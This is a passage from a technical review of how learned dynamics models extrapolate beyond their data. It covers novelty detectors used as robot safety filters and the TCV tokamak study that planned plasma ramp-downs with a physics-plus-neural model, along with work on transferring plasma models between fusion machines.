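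The experimental results matched this analysis. As the researchers moved the steering further from the values recorded near the obstacle, the average nearest-neighbour score never reached the threshold. Disagreement between the networks sometimes fell, probably because they had all learned the same weak response. A third score, which measures how well a separate generative model accounts for the prediction, rose the most, but some dangerous inputs still passed the check.

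The weights that Srinivasan and colleagues use avoid this failure because they depend on the distance between inputs as well as between states. With ρ at 0.97, though, even a large difference in input changes the bound only slightly.

### Training the model to respond

To correct the weak response, Yu and colleagues add a penalty during training:

max(0, target − squared sensitivity to the input)

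The sensitivity is the overall size of the derivatives of the predicted state with respect to the input. The penalty applies only to the 20–30% of training examples with the closest neighbours, because a strong response where data are sparse could magnify errors.

In tests, the detectors acted as safety filters that overrode a random driver whenever an action looked unfamiliar. The real robot was a four-legged Unitree Go2, trained on an hour of collision-free driving.

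| Detector | Simulated car, safe runs: without penalty | With penalty | Real robot, safe runs: without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 60% | 80% | 24% | 38% |
| Generative model | 91% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Disagreement between networks | 38% | 44% | 15% | 75% |

In the block task that Seo and colleagues had used, training the whole system with the penalty reduced failures from 11.8% to 4.7% over 1,000 simulated trials, but unfinished runs rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. A looser threshold gave 8.5% failures and 0.7% unfinished runs, both lower than the original system's rates.

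*WAtcher* reports related results for a classifier that judges whether a robot's proposed action is safe. On actions proposed by the robot's own policy, the classifier was 80.2% accurate without a predicted future, 81.1% accurate with a prediction that ignored the proposed action, and 85.3% accurate with one that took the action into account.

The penalty makes the model respond to inputs that the data do not cover, but it contains no information about what those inputs do. It encourages a minimum size of response and leaves the direction to the data, whereas the penalty that Ibrahim and colleagues used for insulin corrected the direction without fixing the size. Too strong a response can also do harm. In the block task, raising the target from 8 to 12 increased failures to 12.8%, slightly more than with no penalty.

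## Shutting down a fusion plasma with a model learned from 311 pulses

Known physics can sometimes determine how a model should respond where data are missing. Researchers at a Swiss fusion experiment built a model from physics and a small dataset, then used it to shut down plasmas under conditions for which they had almost no recordings.

Their machine is the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV) in Lausanne. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. In *A simple model of current ramp down in the ITER tokamak*, Fitzpatrick (2026) compares a tokamak to a transformer because a changing current in a central coil drives a current through the plasma. In ITER, a far larger tokamak under construction in France, the plasma current should reach 15 million amperes. The current's magnetic field will hold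 about 2 gigajoules, roughly the energy of half a tonne of TNT.

Operators end each run, or pulse, with a ramp-down, in which they lower the plasma's current. If they lose control while the plasma still has a lot of energy, the plasma can vanish within milliseconds, which is called a disruption. The escaping heat damages the wall, and the collapsing current induces large forces in the machine (Rea, 2026, a lecture by a co-author of the TCV study).

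A careless ramp-down can itself cause a disruption. One danger is excessive density, which physicists measure with the Greenwald fraction:

f = nπa²/I

Here n is the plasma's density in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, a is the radius of the ring's cross-section in metres, and I is the current in millions of amperes. The plasma tends to become unstable as f approaches 1. If f is 0.8 at 140 kiloamperes (kA) and the current is lowered to 112 kA before the density falls, f rises to 1. The plasma can also drift up or down into the wall, and its magnetic field lines can wind too tightly.

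Pulses are expensive, so data are scarce, especially for dense, high-pressure plasmas like those a power plant would need. Collecting more data on these plasmas is risky. When the Joint European Torus (JET) in Britain raised its current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes, the share of pulses that disrupted rose from about 20% to about 50%. Wang, Pau and colleagues cite these JET figures in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (2025). They trained their own model on 311 TCV pulses. Only five of these were in the high-performance regime, and none of those five had a complete ramp-down.

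### Which parts are physics and which are learned

The core of the model is an energy balance for the heat W stored in the plasma:

dW/dt = −W/τ + I²N₁ − nVN₂ + P

The first term is heat leaking out, the second is heating by the plasma's own current, the third is energy lost as radiation, and P is the power that operators add with particle beams and microwaves. V is the plasma's volume. The form of the equation comes from physics, while neural networks supply N₁ and N₂. A similar equation describes the number of particles.

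The time τ, which measures how long the plasma retains its heat, combines three learned factors:

τ = (power law) × N₃ × (high-confinement factor)

The power law multiplies powers of quantities such as current, density and heating, with exponents set by training. Fusion researchers have long used this form. The network N₃ can adjust the result up or down by at most 25%. The last factor applies only in "H-mode", a state in which the plasma retains heat better, and it fades out when heating drops below a learned threshold.

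Formulas then convert these quantities into three warning signs, including the Greenwald fraction. A neural network predicts the fourth, the speed at which a vertical drift would grow, because no simple formula gives it.

In training, Wang and colleagues ran the model through ramp-downs and compared the whole rollout with the recording, so the fit penalised accumulated error as well as one-step error. On 131 held-out pulses, predictions of most quantities stayed within tens of percent, but the worst 5% of cases could have large errors. They then refitted only the confinement laws to 44 pulses with currents up to 200 kA. They had too few such pulses to hold any out, so the final model was not tested on independent data before the experiments.

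For comparison, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) describes a neural network without this physical structure, trained on about 18,000 pulses from the American tokamak DIII-D. It predicted different quantities in the steady phase of the pulse, so the difference in pulse counts does not measure how much data the physical structure saves.

### Planning for many possible plasmas

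The planner had to bring the plasma to a current of 40 kA and an energy of 0.5 kJ quickly, without a disruption. It could vary the current, the beam heating, and the plasma's height and width. It simulated many plasmas, with different starting states and different random errors in the model, rather than planning for a single predicted one. Half began in H-mode and half in the ordinary state. The random factor on heat confinement had a standard deviation of 7.5%, and the one on radiated power had a standard deviation of 50%, according to the study's preprint (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025).

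The inputs depended only on time, so a single plan had to work for all these plasmas. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varied the plan and favoured changes that improved its average score. The model could simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs per second on one processor, which made this search practical.

The planner penalized crossing a limit only if more than 5% of the simulated plasmas crossed it, so 40 of 1,000 simulated plasmas could exceed the density limit without a penalty. Requiring every plasma to stay within every limit might have made the plan very slow, which has its own risks. The 5% applies to the simulated plasmas and does not bound the real risk, partly because the researchers chose some of the random errors by judgement and held each one constant during a ramp-down.

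### Nine pulses at TCV

Two earlier pulses with an unoptimised plan had disrupted at about 80 kA and 4 kilojoules. The researchers then ran nine pulses with optimised plans:

| Pulse | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First optimised plan | Reached both goals before disrupting, but with poor position control |
| 2–3 | Software debugging | Position control still faulty |
| 4 | Position control corrected | Disrupted after vertical control failed |
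| 5 | Plan allowed for position errors | Ended at low current and energy |
| 6–7 | Model and plan updated | Ended below 40 kA, faster than the unoptimised plan and without disrupting |
| 8–9 | Starting current raised from 140 to 170 kA | Ended below 40 kA |

On the fourth pulse, a small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall raised the growth rate of the vertical drift about tenfold. The researchers added such errors to the simulated plasmas and optimised the plan again. The sixth pulse had similar gap errors, but its growth rate hardly changed. With no gap error, the fourth pulse's plan would have been the more stable of the two, so a planner that treated its model as exact would have chosen it.

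The researchers retrained the model four times during the campaign. Updating the model and the plan took less than ten hours. By the seventh pulse, the plan could lower the current immediately without crossing the density limit. Earlier plans had delayed this until the density fell.

The preprint compares the current and energy at the end of each optimised pulse with those of five earlier high-performance pulses. It uses the Mann–Whitney test, which depends only on how the values rank, and reports p-values, the probabilities of rankings at least this favourable if the optimised plans made no difference. The p-values match a one-sided test, and this makes it possible to work out how often an optimised pulse did better when paired with an earlier one.

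| | Without the two debugging pulses | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Energy: p-value | 0.0025 | 0.0020 |
| Energy: pairs in which the optimised pulse ended lower | 34 of 35 | 43 of 45 |
| Current: p-value | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| Current: pairs in which the optimised pulse ended lower | 30 of 35 | 32 of 45 |

The evidence is strong for energy, but the evidence for current depends on leaving out the debugging pulses. The test also treats the pulses as independent samples, although the researchers used results from earlier pulses to design later ones, and the condition of the machine's walls changes over time. Wang and colleagues urge caution because the samples are small.

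### A forecast fixed before the pulse

For the last two pulses, the researchers raised the starting current by about 20%, producing a plasma for which TCV had no ramp-down data. They recorded their forecast before running the pulses, a method fusion researchers call a predict-first experiment.

The real pulse tested the model in ways that held-out data could not. Operators had planned the held-out pulses without the model, whereas the new plan came from searching the model's predictions, and such a search can exploit the model's errors. The real pulse also included faults that the simulation might lack. The forecast was fixed in advance, so nobody could adjust the model afterwards to match the result. Cunningham and colleagues did make such adjustments when they reproduced an airliner incident.

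On the ninth pulse, the measurements mostly stayed within the predicted range, and the forecasts of stored energy and density were accurate. The plasma left H-mode earlier than expected, partly because the machine did not hold the plasma in its planned shape. The eighth pulse departed further from the forecast because a heating beam lost power and a magnetic instability appeared at the start, and the uncertainty model included neither. The plasma still shut down safely, but that may have been luck.

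Two successes are weak evidence that the forecast's probabilities were right, especially since a wide predicted range is easier to stay within. The combination of a 170 kA current with high pressure and a density near the limit was new to the model, but the current alone may not have been, because the refitting data included pulses up to 200 kA. FourCastNet's training data had a similar gap when they lacked strong tropical storms.

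### Why a small extrapolation does not justify a large one

Suppose the true confinement time is proportional to a power of the current, and the model's exponent is wrong by 0.2. Raising the current by 20% then makes the prediction wrong by a factor of 1.2^0.2, or about 4%, which is within the 7.5% spread the planner allowed for. Raising it 50-fold makes the prediction wrong by a factor of 50^0.2, or about 2.2. Given the other sources of error, a single pulse at 20% higher current could hardly distinguish the two exponents.

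Wang and colleagues therefore propose extending the range in small steps and retraining after each one. They argue that new tokamaks will raise their performance gradually, so the model never needs to extrapolate far. Researchers expect disruptions in ITER to be harmless below 3 million amperes, and going from there to the full 15 million would take nine steps of 20%. Unlike safe exploration with Gaussian process bounds, this approach has no formal limit on the error at the next step. At JET, a step of about this size more than doubled the rate of disruptions, and a system can also cross a tipping point between two steps.

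Moving to a larger machine changes the speed of the process as well. In *On the timescales of controlled termination of tokamak plasmas* (Van Mulders and Sauter, 2026), the researchers start from the energy in the plasma's magnetic field. If no more energy enters, the plasma's resistance R turns this energy into heat, and the current decays as

I(t) = I(0) × e^(−t/τ), with τ = L/R

where L measures how much magnetic energy the plasma stores for a given current, and τ is now the decay time of the current. (L and R are not really constant, so the formula is only a guide.) The decay time is 0.033 seconds for TCV, 2.87 for JET and 63.2 for ITER. Lowering the current much faster makes current flow backwards in the plasma's outer layer and concentrates the rest near the centre.

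In the simulations, lowering the current to 20% over one decay time τ means a rate of about 7 million amperes per second at TCV but only 0.2 million at ITER. A planner that applied TCV's rate to ITER would lower the current in under two seconds instead of about a minute. Measuring time in units of τ removes most of this difference, and the current concentrated in a similar way in all the simulated machines. But the simulations leave out the heat from fusion reactions, and a model cannot learn its effects from TCV data either.

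### Attempts to transfer models between machines

Later work has mostly found that a model trained on one tokamak does badly on another. *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation* (2026) reports that disruption predictors become far less accurate when used on a new device, and *Machine learning prediction of plasma behavior from discharge configurations on WEST* (2026) calls transfer to another tokamak "an unresolved challenge".

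Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, trained a network to predict how fast a vertical drift of the plasma grows. They used 10,162 recorded plasma states from the American tokamak Alcator C-Mod and 8,734 simulated scenarios for SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is developing. On cases left out of training, the average error in the growth rate was 5.4 per second for C-Mod and 12.7 per second for SPARC. Because the training data included SPARC scenarios, these errors do not show how well the network would work on a machine absent from that data. A physics code computed the growth rates treated as correct, so the network's accuracy on the real SPARC is also unknown.

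A model trained on several machines may still need data from a new one to be accurate there. *Towards Data-Efficient Cross-Device Generalization of Grad-Shafranov Equilibria via Transfer Learning Neural Operator* (2026) tests networks that model a plasma's magnetic field. The best network trained on several machines had errors between 14% and 35% on three unfamiliar shapes when it had no data from them.

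More data from one narrow set of conditions can even make extrapolation worse. Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Forecasting to Feedback*, trained models on data from a physics simulator of the Chinese tokamak EXL-50U. When the data varied neither the plasma's physical properties nor its target current, increasing them from 500 to 5,000 runs cut the error under familiar conditions from 0.345 to 0.135 but raised it elsewhere from 0.960 to 1.060. The researchers then trained a controller on each model and tested it in the simulator under six conditions:

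| What varied in the training data | Average forecast error | Runs completed | Average share of run completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 88.5% |
| Physical properties | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% |
| Target current | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% |
| Both | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% |

The model with the smallest forecast error did not produce the most reliable controller. Each model had only one controller, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Controllers trained with random disturbances added to their actions completed only 5 of 24 runs, compared with 19 for those trained without disturbances. At TCV, by contrast, planning for random errors helped, perhaps because the researchers had chosen an error that had just caused a disruption.

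Members of the TCV team have since extended their approach from ramp-downs to whole pulses. *Technical Aspects of Plasma Operational Simulation (POPSIM)* (Wang, Keith and colleagues, 2025) describes software that combines physical equations with learned parts and can simulate faults such as a loss of heating. Such simulations could be used to plan for events like the beam failure on the eighth pulse, if someone anticipates those events and includes them.

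### When an equation helps and when it misleads

An equation helps extrapolation most when it holds by definition or follows from a conservation law. The Greenwald fraction has the same formula at any current, and energy must balance in any tokamak, but the learned terms in the energy balance may be wrong outside the training data. Limiting N₃ to 25% prevents a large correction far from the data, but it also prevents the network from correcting a power law that is wrong by more than that. The danger threshold of 1 for the Greenwald fraction is also only approximate, because physicists do not fully understand the density limit.

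In the first optimised pulses at TCV, an incorrect equation in the control software, outside the learned model, sent the plasma to the wrong position. The equation contained an old term proportional to 1/I², which stays constant while the current I is steady but grows about twelvefold in the new conditions, as the current falls from 140 to 40 kA. More training data for the dynamics model would not have corrected this error.

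An equation can also be correct but omit something important. The TCV model has no terms for impurity build-up or for the magnetic instability that appeared on the eighth pulse, and both have often caused disruptions at JET.

Even models built entirely from physics can give different answers if they simplify the plasma differently. Van Mulders and Sauter cite an earlier model that put ITER's minimum ramp-down time at 14.7 seconds. That figure depends on shrinking the plasma against the outer wall, which the wall may not withstand. Fitzpatrick finds that the planned 60-second ramp-down is feasible if the plasma starts hot enough, but that a much faster one would probably trigger a disruption.
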